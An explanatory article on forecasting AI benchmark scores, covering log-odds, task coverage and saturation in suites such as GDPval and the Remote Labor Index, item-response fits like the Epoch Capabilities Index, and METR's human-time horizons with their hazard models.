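# Extrapolating AI benchmark scores from task coverage and saturation

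## What coverage and saturation mean, and what is being predicted

A benchmark, or task suite, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The tasks may be exam questions with an answer key, software bugs with tests that a repair must pass, or office assignments that a professional marks. Researchers run an AI system on the tasks and publish its solved share, which is the fraction it completes to the required standard. Because the tasks stay the same, the scores of successive systems form a series, which researchers can extend to predict when the score will reach 90%, or when AI systems will be able to do the kind of work from which the tasks came.

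"Coverage" can mean how much of a suite a system has solved, or how much of a field of work the suite represents. "Saturation" describes a suite, but people often think it describes the field.

### Scores, saturation and log-odds

A suite is saturated when scores are so close to the highest attainable score, called the ceiling, that the suite no longer separates better systems from worse ones. The ceiling may be below 100% because some tasks contain errors and graders sometimes reject good work. The floor is the region near zero where systems of quite different strength all fail almost every task. Near the ceiling or the floor, a real improvement changes the score very little.

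Percentages are therefore an uneven ruler for progress. A common remedy is to convert them to log-odds. For a score p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A system that completes half its tasks has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. At 75% the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds 1.10. At 90% they are 9 to 1 and 2.20, and at 96.4% they are 27 to 1 and 3.30. Every step in this sequence triples the odds and adds the same 1.10 to the log-odds, while the gain in percentage points shrinks from 25 to 15 to about 6. On a chart of percentages the progress seems to be petering out; on a chart of log-odds it is a straight line.

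The log-odds scale is convenient for extrapolation because it has no upper or lower limit and turns an S-shaped (logistic) curve into a straight line. But converting scores to log-odds doesn't guarantee that progress will be steady on that scale. If a suite's ceiling is 90%, its scores will bend away from the line as they approach 90%.

### O*NET and two suites of professional work

Two benchmarks of professional work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, show how much a score depends on the choice of tasks and the scoring rule. GDPval's design starts from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists the tasks in each occupation with ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is.

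OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. They had a language model classify each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital, weighted each task by the average of its three ratings, and kept the occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weight. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists five occupations for every sector except retail trade, which has four. They range from lawyers and software developers to registered nurses and shipping clerks. For jobs like nursing that involve much more than desk work, GDPval tests only the part that produces a file, such as a care plan.

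Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a written request, often with reference files, and the deliverable an expert produced. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI has published 220 tasks, five per occupation, as a "gold" subset, and its headline results come from this subset.

Each task is scored by blind comparison, in which an expert from the same occupation receives the request and ranks two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison with the human expert's work counts as a win, a tie or a loss for the system. Patwardhan and colleagues had each system attempt every task three times and had three graders judge each attempt, so each system received nine verdicts per task. The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, on a measure that counts it as half a disagreement when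 one grader chooses a win and another a tie. The blinding was imperfect because Claude models tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 whole freelance projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the deliverable the professional made. The mean completion time is 28.9 hours and the median is 11.5. Much of the work is visual or audio, including 3D models, animation, architectural plans and music.

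Human evaluators compare the AI system's deliverable with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts: it falls short of the professional's work and a reasonable client would not accept it, it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work and a reasonable client would accept it, or it is acceptable and better overall. The majority of three evaluators decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that receive either of the top two verdicts. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the deliverables failed, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as the work gets harder to fault. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%, or six projects.

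When scores are that low, an automation rate shows little about how the failed deliverables differ. So Mazeika and colleagues also have evaluators compare two AI deliverables for the same project, and convert the preferences into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. A difference of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 that evaluators prefer the higher-rated AI's deliverable. Elo is a log-odds scale, with about 174 points to one unit of natural log-odds.

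The scoring rule also includes the judge. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes an AI judge that was tuned until its average matched the human verdicts on four earlier systems. When tested on two newer systems, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where human evaluators passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's where they passed 8.33%. It still ranked the systems largely as the humans did. A forecast of a Remote Labor Index score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who judges the projects.

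### The two kinds of coverage

The solved share is coverage of the suite by the system. Domain coverage is something else: the fraction of the tasks in a field of work that the suite represents. GDPval has a high value for one and a low value for the other. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, put the top score in February 2026 at 74%, counting wins and ties. Yet when Patwardhan and colleagues matched the gold subset to O*NET, it touched only 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or 14%. (The 1,470 are presumably the tasks of the 44 occupations alone, about 33 each, since O*NET describes hundreds of occupations. The full set of 1,320 GDPval tasks may well touch more of them.)

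So it is false to say that AI "covers 74%" of this work. The score is not direct evidence either way about the 86% of O*NET tasks that the gold subset does not cover.

Domain coverage also depends on how finely one divides the field. By the same count, GDPval's gold subset covers 26 of O*NET's 41 work activities (63%) and 25 of its 35 skills (71%). Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to distrust these larger figures. Even the most detailed activities in O*NET include items as generic as "Retrieve information from electronic sources", and a suite can cover many of those without representing much of anybody's job. The 14% figure also has a weakness: it gives every listed task equal weight, so a task that fills half of a lawyer's week counts the same as one that comes up twice a year. Weighting tasks by O*NET's frequency ratings might raise or lower the figure.

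Mazeika and colleagues sorted the Remote Labor Index's projects by Upwork's own classification, and the projects fall into 23 of its 64 categories, or 36%. At launch, the suite had a domain coverage of 36% but a solved share of 2.5%, the reverse of GDPval's pattern. The 36% and the 14% are not comparable, though, because an Upwork category such as video and animation is far broader than one O*NET task.

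### Beating an expert and satisfying a client

GDPval's 74% and the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% measure different things, even apart from the difference in tasks. GDPval's figure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a grader prefers the system's work to an expert's. The Remote Labor Index's figure is the share of projects in which the system's work is good enough to use.

Two hypothetical systems attempt the same hundred tasks. The first always produces work that a client would accept but that is slightly less polished than the expert's, so its win rate is 0% and its rate of acceptable work is 100%. The second beats the expert on half the tasks and produces unusable files for the rest, so it scores 50% on both measures. The second system therefore ranks higher by win rate but lower by rate of acceptable work.

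The gap is also large in practice. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the expert's and asked other experts to rate how bad they were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the new rater preferred the model's work. GPT-5's win rate in the same paper was 39%. If the re-rated losses are typical, at most 29% of the remaining 61% was unfit for use, or about 18% of the total, so roughly four-fifths of the same deliverables were usable.

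The Remote Labor Index is not lenient, however. Its evaluators also see the professional's work, and a system passes only if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional did. Mazeika and colleagues describe the automation rate as the probability of a win or tie against the human under their standards. The two benchmarks differ in how they treat work that is slightly worse. On GDPval, a grader who slightly prefers the expert's version records a loss. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators are told to forgive minor flaws of the kind that the professional's own deliverable contains, and to fail work only for shortcomings that would matter to a client.

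The score therefore depends heavily on how ties are counted. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74% by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, plots the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. Brand and Burnham prefer wins plus ties because that is closer to what the Remote Labor Index measures, and because nobody knows the highest achievable win rate, since some tasks may leave little room to improve on the expert.

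That last point also counts against Patwardhan and colleagues' claim that their metric, a win rate, has no "upper limit" and so will not saturate as other scores do. Their reason is that one can replace the human baseline with ever stronger AI models, but doing so produces a new quantity. A 60% win rate against a human expert and a 60% win rate against last year's best model do not belong on the same trend line, so the old series ends when the baseline changes.

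### What a score is supposed to predict

Suppose the best system scores 74% on GDPval. One person concludes that the score will pass 90% next year, another that scores on a tougher suite will soon rise too, and a third that AI can do, or will soon be able to do, about three-quarters of office work. People call all three conclusions extrapolation, but each requires an assumption beyond the score.

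Predicting later scores on the same suite requires an assumption about how hard the tasks that systems still fail are. Even if capability, a single number for a system's general strength estimated from its scores on many suites, rises steadily, the score may not. If a quarter of the tasks are unsolved, the score will rise quickly if they are only slightly harder than the rest and stall if they are much harder. An overall percentage contains almost no information about this difficulty distribution, the way a suite's tasks range from easy to hard for AI systems. Test conditions also have to stay the same, because a score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that sets its tools, memory, time limit and budget. In the original Remote Labor Index runs, the harness for computer use stopped a session after one hour by default. The Center for AI Safety's more recent runs allow up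 to 24 hours per project and add a second AI agent that criticizes the draft. These changes presumably account for some of the rise to the latest top score, 15.8%.

Predicting scores on a harder suite requires the stronger assumption that the same capability drives both scores and that we know how far apart the two suites are on its scale. In February 2026, when the top score on GDPval was 74%, Brand and Burnham put the top score on the Remote Labor Index at 4%. In log-odds these are 1.05 and −3.18, a gap of 4.2. If both scores rose by the same amount in log-odds, GDPval would be at about 98.5% when the Remote Labor Index reached 50%, and would have stopped being informative long before then. There is little reason to expect them to rise in parallel, because GDPval is mostly research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index leans toward images, video and sound, where current systems are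 weaker. Some unknown part of the gap reflects a difference in the kind of work rather than its difficulty.

Using a score to predict how well AI will do work that no suite contains means assuming that the tested tasks resemble the untested ones in whatever makes work hard for AI. The way people build suites weakens that assumption. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting weeks to see whether the result was any good, and they say that a system with a 100% automation rate might still do worse than humans at such work. They also left out content writing, on the grounds that AI systems could already do much of it, which biases the suite toward understating what AI can do. GDPval puts all the necessary context into the request, whereas a lawyer, in OpenAI's example, may have to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is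 the right thing to write.

The obvious check is to test models directly on such work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although the six included the top two models on Epoch's capability index. The tasks all came from one employer, a research organization, so it would be rash to apply the result to other offices.

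## How the spread of task difficulty shapes the rise of a score

Placing tasks and systems on one scale helps predict a suite's next score. Each task has a difficulty d and each system a capability C. In the simplest case, a system completes every task whose difficulty is below its capability and fails all the others, so its score is the fraction of tasks with d below C. A small gain in capability adds only the tasks just above the old level. The score therefore rises quickly as C moves through a range of difficulty that contains many tasks, and slowly where there are few.

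If task difficulties form one cluster, with a few easy tasks, many middling ones and a few hard ones, the score follows an S-curve as capability increases. It rises slowly while capability passes the few easy tasks, quickly through the many middling ones, and slowly again when only the hardest remain.

Real systems are less tidy, and may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. So each task needs a probability of success, P(C, d), which rises from 0 to 1 as capability passes the task's difficulty. The expected solved share of a suite with N tasks is the average of these probabilities:

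S(C) = (1/N) × [P(C, d₁) + P(C, d₂) + … + P(C, d_N)].

The usual choice for P is based on the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

P(C, d) = σ(a(C − d)).

A system whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and the number a determines how sharply its chance of success changes around that point. This is a standard formula of item response theory, a statistical framework from educational testing that lets testers compare students who sat different exams.

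Even a suite of equally hard tasks has an S-shaped score, because the chance of success on each task rises gradually. Spreading out the difficulties makes the curve flatter. For a single bell-shaped cluster with standard deviation s, the score of the whole suite is close to a logistic curve with a slope α given by

1/α² ≈ 1/a² + 3s²/π².

If every task has a slope of 2, a suite of equally hard tasks also has a slope of 2. Spreading the tasks' difficulty to a standard deviation of 3.5 units lowers the suite's slope to 0.5.

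### One formula for a whole suite

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, leave out the individual tasks and apply the same kind of formula to a suite's overall score:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here D is the difficulty of the suite, meaning the capability at which a system scores 50%. The slope α reflects how widely the tasks differ in difficulty, and a high α means that they differ little. In log-odds the formula becomes

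ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D),

so every unit of capability adds α to the log-odds. Two suites such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index will rise in parallel on that scale only if they have the same slope.

If the best system scores 20% on each of two suites, one with a slope of 2 and the other with a slope of 0.5, both scores are −1.39 in log-odds. A one-unit rise in capability raises the score to 0.61 in log-odds, or about 65%, on the steep suite, but only to −0.89, or about 29%, on the shallow one.

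| Capability relative to today | Score if α = 2 | Score if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3% | 13% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| +1 | 65% | 29% |
| +2 | 93% | 40% |
| +3 | 99% | 53% |

The current score therefore doesn't determine the next gain, but an earlier score helps a lot in predicting it. If a system one unit weaker scored 3%, the slope is 2, and if it scored 13%, the slope is 0.5. A forecaster who draws a straight line through past scores in log-odds uses this information, and doesn't need to estimate capability as long as it grows steadily over time. But the forecast relies on the slope staying the same.

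Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its capability index, includes a real pair of this kind. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4 index points, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* reports that the best systems have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the rise takes about two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Which suite is harder also depends on the system's capability. A system at 140 points should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a system at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

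People who build suites thus face a trade-off, described in the LessWrong forum essay *A benchmark is a sensor*. Tasks of similar difficulty separate systems well, but only within a narrow range of capability. Tasks of very different difficulty work over a wide range, but the results are noisier because there are few tasks at any one level. For example, if 100 tasks each have a slope of 2 and are equally hard, chance alone causes an error of about 0.1 units in the estimated capability of a system in the middle of the range. If their difficulties vary enough to lower the suite's slope to 0.5, the error doubles to about 0.2. But a system three units weaker would still complete about 18 of the varied tasks, and most likely none of the equally hard ones.

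### Estimating capability, difficulty and slope together

Researchers cannot observe C, D or α directly, so they look for the values that best reproduce an incomplete table of scores, with systems in the rows and suites in the columns.

Systems tested on more than one suite link the grid's suites to a common scale. If both suites have a slope of 1 and one system scores 88% on the easy suite and 12% on the hard one, that system is two units above the easy suite's difficulty and two below the hard suite's, so the suites are four units apart. An old system that scores 50% on the easy suite and a new one that scores 50% on the hard suite are then also four units apart, although they have no suite in common. In practice the slopes must be estimated too, which requires scores from at least two systems of different capability on the same suite.

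Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 suites. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of system and suite, even after they left out every system with three scores or fewer. They minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if you stretch the scale and shrink the slopes to match. So they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so one unit is roughly the distance between them.

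The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. It draws on 41 suites, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty instead of a single best one. Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval for each system. The fit allows for some suites being noisier than others and for less scatter near 0% and 100%. To qualify, a system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force capability to rise over time.

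Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that only the differences between systems' ECI values are meaningful. Combined with a suite's difficulty and slope, however, a system's ECI gives an expected score, which can vary widely between suites in the same subject. In the data from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142 at its medium reasoning setting. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, which includes research-level problems.

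The estimates are least reliable for new suites that almost every system fails, which are the ones forecasters most want to know about. A score of 3% is about 3.5 below the midpoint in log-odds, so the midpoint is 1.7 units of capability away if the slope is 2, and 7 units away if the slope is 0.5. It is hard to tell which slope is right from a handful of scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of such suites.

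The S-shape is also less certain than the formula makes it look. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the shape that would result if success were all-or-nothing and the difficulties were spread evenly between two limits. The line accounted for 86.8% of the variance in scores and the logistic curve for 86.4%, so they fit almost equally well. But they lead to different forecasts near the top. A straight line with the same midpoint as a logistic curve, and the same steepness there, reaches 100% when the logistic curve is at 88%. Any forecast of when AI will complete the last tenth of a suite therefore depends on a choice of shape that these data do not justify.

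### Two clusters, or a few very hard tasks

A suite whose tasks fall into an easy group and a hard group doesn't fit the formula, because the slope of its score changes as capability rises. A benchmark designer could easily build such a suite by accident, for example by combining textbook exercises with research problems.

The table below shows the expected scores on three imaginary suites of 100 tasks each. Every task has a slope of 2, and the suites differ only in how many tasks have a difficulty of 0 and how many have a difficulty of 6.

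| Capability | All 100 tasks at 0 | 50 tasks at 0, 50 at 6 | 90 tasks at 0, 10 at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 6% | 11% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 88% | 44% | 79% |
| 2 | 98% | 49% | 88% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 100% | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 100% | 56% | 91% |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 94% | 99% |

The evenly divided suite's score rises unevenly as capability increases steadily down the table. It gains 38 percentage points as capability goes from −1 to 1, only 7 over the next three units, and 43 over the last three.

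This suite's first four scores are 6%, 25%, 44% and 49%. A forecaster who saw only the first two and extended the line in log-odds would expect the next two to be 64% and 90%. The score later reaches 94%, three units after a run of 49%, 50% and 51%, but someone who saw only that run might conclude that AI progress had stalled or that half the tasks were faulty.

With only ten very hard tasks, the score rises much like that of the simple suite until about 80%, then levels off around 90%. Going from 11% to 79% takes two units of capability, and going from 88% to 99% takes five. During the plateau, you can't tell from the average score whether the ten tasks are very hard or broken, although broken tasks would keep the score at 90% permanently.

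It is hard to say how common such suites are, because the fits to dozens of real suites assume a single smooth curve for each one. A plateau would show up only as a shallow slope or a poor fit.

### What results on individual tasks add

Task-level results can reveal these patterns. An average score of 20% on 100 tasks could mean that a system always completes 20 of them and almost never completes the rest, or that it completes each task one time in five. Suppose each task has a slope of 2 and capability rises by one unit. If every task starts with a 20% success rate, the overall score will rise to 65%. If the system always completes 20 tasks and has a success rate of at most 1% on each of the other 80, its success rate on those 80 will rise to at most 7%, and the overall score to no more than about 26%.

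To tell these cases apart, researchers need to run the same system on the same tasks several times. Three attempts per task, as in GDPval, are too few to estimate the difficulty of any single task, since a system with a 20% chance of success will fail all three about half the time. Over a whole suite, though, three attempts per task would show whether successes are concentrated on certain tasks or scattered across all of them.

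Comparing systems on the same tasks gives an estimate of how hard each task is. If a few recent systems sometimes complete a task, better systems will probably complete it reliably before long. When no system has completed a task, the results set only a lower limit on its difficulty, so it may be just out of reach or far beyond current systems. This is one reason researchers look for a proxy for difficulty that doesn't depend on AI results, such as the time a person needs for the task.

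Ho and colleagues used average scores because they wanted a wide variety of suites, and many suites don't have task-level results available. Using averages makes the fit depend on how people group questions into suites. MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with about 16,000 questions, contributes only one number per system. If somebody split a suite into two equally difficult halves, it would count roughly twice as much in the fit, although the questions and answers would be the same.

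### Whether one capability number is enough

The analysis so far assumes that a single number can describe how strong a system is, and there is decent evidence for this as an approximation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* uses rank correlations to compare how 15 suites order systems, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs of suites in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But some of this agreement comes from comparing old systems with new ones. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so these correlations are better evidence that one number can separate generations of AI than that it can separate systems released around the same time.

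For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts the ECI of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. For the mathematics and software figures, Epoch AI keeps each suite's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates only the system's capability, using its scores in that field. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a higher figure for mathematics means that the system does better on mathematics suites than on the others. Astra does about as well in mathematics as one would expect of a system with a general ECI of 170.

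A gap of six points can change a predicted score a lot. On a suite with a difficulty of 166 and a slope of 0.21, Astra's general figure predicts a score of 50%, its mathematics figure 70% and its software figure 40%. With a slope of 0.08, the mathematics and software predictions would be 58% and 46%. The choice of figure can also reverse a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is two points behind Astra overall, at 164, but three points ahead in software, at 167.

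This split could be partly noise. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the general ECI of o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are about three to five points wide, and an ECI for one field should be less certain because it rests on fewer suites. Very high scores add to the uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that suite. On a suite with a slope of 0.21, going from 98% to 99% corresponds to a rise of more than three ECI points.

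The pattern in Anthropic's models is harder to dismiss because it recurs. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better in software and worse in mathematics than their general ECI would predict, though the mathematics gap was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Ho and colleagues had already noticed something similar in individual scores. Their formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of software repairs, and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, which tests whether systems can locate photographs. The errors tended to go the other way for Google's Gemini models.

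Sometimes the differences appear within a single suite. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a suite of long office assignments. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse.

An obvious remedy is to use more than one number. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the data with four numbers and treats each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker. Epoch AI instead publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each suite, so a single ECI can combine results from different settings. Its figures for separate fields also can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software over the years, because Epoch AI's method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

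A difference of a few points between fields matters more in short forecasts than in long ones. It is a minor correction to the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it can be larger than the whole gain expected from the next model release.

The single scale works even less well for people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered groups of people into the fit of Ho and colleagues as if they were AI systems. With all 38 suites included, average people came out as more capable than experts in their own fields. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests, which are easy for humans but were hard for AI for a long time, so these scores counted as success on very difficult tasks.

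Some of this is due to missing data, since most of the groups had only two to four scores. When the Lab added rough estimates for the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average people, who still ranked too high. Removing eight suites on which humans and AI find different things hard restored the expected order, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. The D in the formula is difficulty for AI systems, which can be high on common-sense tasks that people find easy.

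## Whether human completion time measures difficulty for AI

When every AI system fails a task, the results set only a lower limit on its difficulty. Forecasters therefore need a measure that rises with difficulty for AI and that they can observe before any system succeeds. They usually use human completion time, the time a skilled person needs for the task. Benchmark builders can measure it before they test any AI system, and everybody understands its units.

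Whether human completion time measures difficulty for AI depends on how steeply AI success falls as tasks get longer. That steepness differs a great deal between software tasks and other kinds of work.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, made this approach popular. Kwa, West and colleagues (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025) timed people with relevant expertise as they worked on software and research tasks, and ran AI systems on the same tasks. The current suite has 228 tasks. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), about four engineers typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks without valid measurements, METR uses an expert's estimate. Each AI system attempts a task several times, and a program scores the results.

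METR then fits a curve to each system's results. If t is a task's human completion time and p is the system's chance of success, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t).

This is the logistic formula of the previous section, with ln h as capability and ln t as difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, a system with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

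A forecaster can use the curve to predict the score on a suite that nobody has run, as long as it is known how long its tasks take people. On a suite with equal numbers of one-hour, four-hour and sixteen-hour tasks, this system should score 50%. A successor with an eight-hour horizon should score 63%, and one with a sixteen-hour horizon should score 75%.

A horizon can also refer to a stricter success rate. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as

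h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. It is a quarter of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1, and about a tenth if the slope is 0.6.

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, and found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend, they predicted that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. Growth has since been faster. In a note for METR (2026) on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors estimated that the horizon had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months.

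The same note explains that a four-hour horizon is measured in hours of human labor, and that the system may finish in minutes. It corrects the common misreading that the system can work alone for four hours.

A system tends to complete some tasks of a given length every time and fail others of the same length every time, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on every task of that length. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. The figure would be about 60% if a system's runs on a task were independent and each had the chance of success given by the fitted curve. Something besides length must therefore affect whether a system completes a task.

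### Long tasks as chains of steps

One explanation for why longer tasks should be harder is that they contain more chances to fail. Suppose a task consists of n steps, all of which must succeed, and the system fails at each step with probability ε. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is

(1 − ε)^n.

With a 1% error rate per step, success falls to 50% at about 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the task length at which this happens, so with a 0.5% error rate it is about 138 steps.

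This would explain why horizons grow exponentially. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that error rates tend to fall as a power of training compute, which has grown exponentially, so each year the error rate shrinks by a constant factor and the horizon grows by a constant factor. An improvement in per-step reliability that looks modest is enough to turn an hour-long horizon into a day-long one.

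Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to METR's results. He treated each minute of human work as carrying the same risk of failure, an assumption that statisticians call a constant hazard. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h).

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The resulting curve looks much like METR's for short tasks but drops faster for long ones. At four times the 50% horizon, it predicts 6% success, while METR's curve with a slope of 1 predicts 20%.

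The cleanest test is to lengthen a task without changing anything else. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports such a test, with 10,664 runs on computer-generated tasks of varying length. Geometric decay, in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by a constant factor, was the best fit for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task type. In the other eight, success held up until some critical length and then collapsed. The type of task affected the rate of decay almost as much as the choice of model did. Treating a task as a chain of steps therefore works well when the steps are all of one kind, but some kinds of step can be much riskier than others.

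That makes it harder to infer the hazard from METR's mixed suite. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on, because success on long tasks was higher than a constant hazard predicts. But a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern even if every task has a constant hazard. Suppose a system has a half-life of one hour on half of a suite's tasks and ten hours on the other half. Average success drops from 100% to 72% over the first hour of task length, a relative loss of 28%. Between ten and eleven hours it drops from 25.0% to 23.4%, a relative loss of 7%, because by then nearly all the successes come from the tasks with the ten-hour half-life.

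*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish between the two explanations and proposes using repeated runs to do so. If the risk of failure at each moment stays constant, an AI is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk grows as the work goes on, the two short successes are more likely. In METR's older data, this comparison favored a growing risk for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, it did so for three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way. A looser comparison of the newer data, restricted to tasks that people had been timed on, favored a growing risk for none of ten models.

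Even the positive results have two possible explanations. Errors may compound within a task, or tasks that take people longer may be harder for AI out of proportion to their length. Zhao suggests settling the question by testing systems on the same task cut off at several points.

The dispute matters most to forecasters at high success rates. If a system has a 50% horizon of 100 hours, its 99% horizon is about 87 minutes under a constant hazard, an hour under METR's curve with a slope of 1, and less than three minutes under the same curve with a slope of 0.6.

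### How well time tracks difficulty in software

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested the link between human completion time and difficulty for AI without starting from METR's curve. They collected the results of many models on METR's original 170 tasks and on four other suites: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval and Cybench (computer-security challenges). They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for AI from the models' successes and failures alone, then compared those estimates with human completion time.

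On METR's tasks, human completion time closely tracked difficulty for AI. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, and the linear fit accounted for 81% of the variance (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

Liu and colleagues then used that line to convert difficulty into human time on the other suites. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the median estimate rose from each band to the next. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the actual time of the first person to solve the challenge, though the R² was only 0.45. These checks support the link for software and security work but provide little evidence about GDPval, where Liu and colleagues didn't compare their estimates with human times and used an AI judge to score the work. A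 BRIDGE estimate of three hours for a GDPval task means that the task is as hard for AI as a METR task that takes a person three hours.

BRIDGE's estimate that horizons double about every six months is less independent of METR's than it seems, because it uses METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours. The method also needs AI successes to estimate difficulty, so it can't reliably estimate the difficulty of tasks that no model has solved. Liu and colleagues dropped the Cybench tasks that every model had failed for this reason. To forecast performance on such tasks, a forecaster still has to time people and assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI holds.

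Even on METR's own suite, the relationship between difficulty for AI and the logarithm of human completion time isn't perfectly linear. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated it from 26 AI systems, allowing for a curve. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and the relationship was close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line did, mostly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

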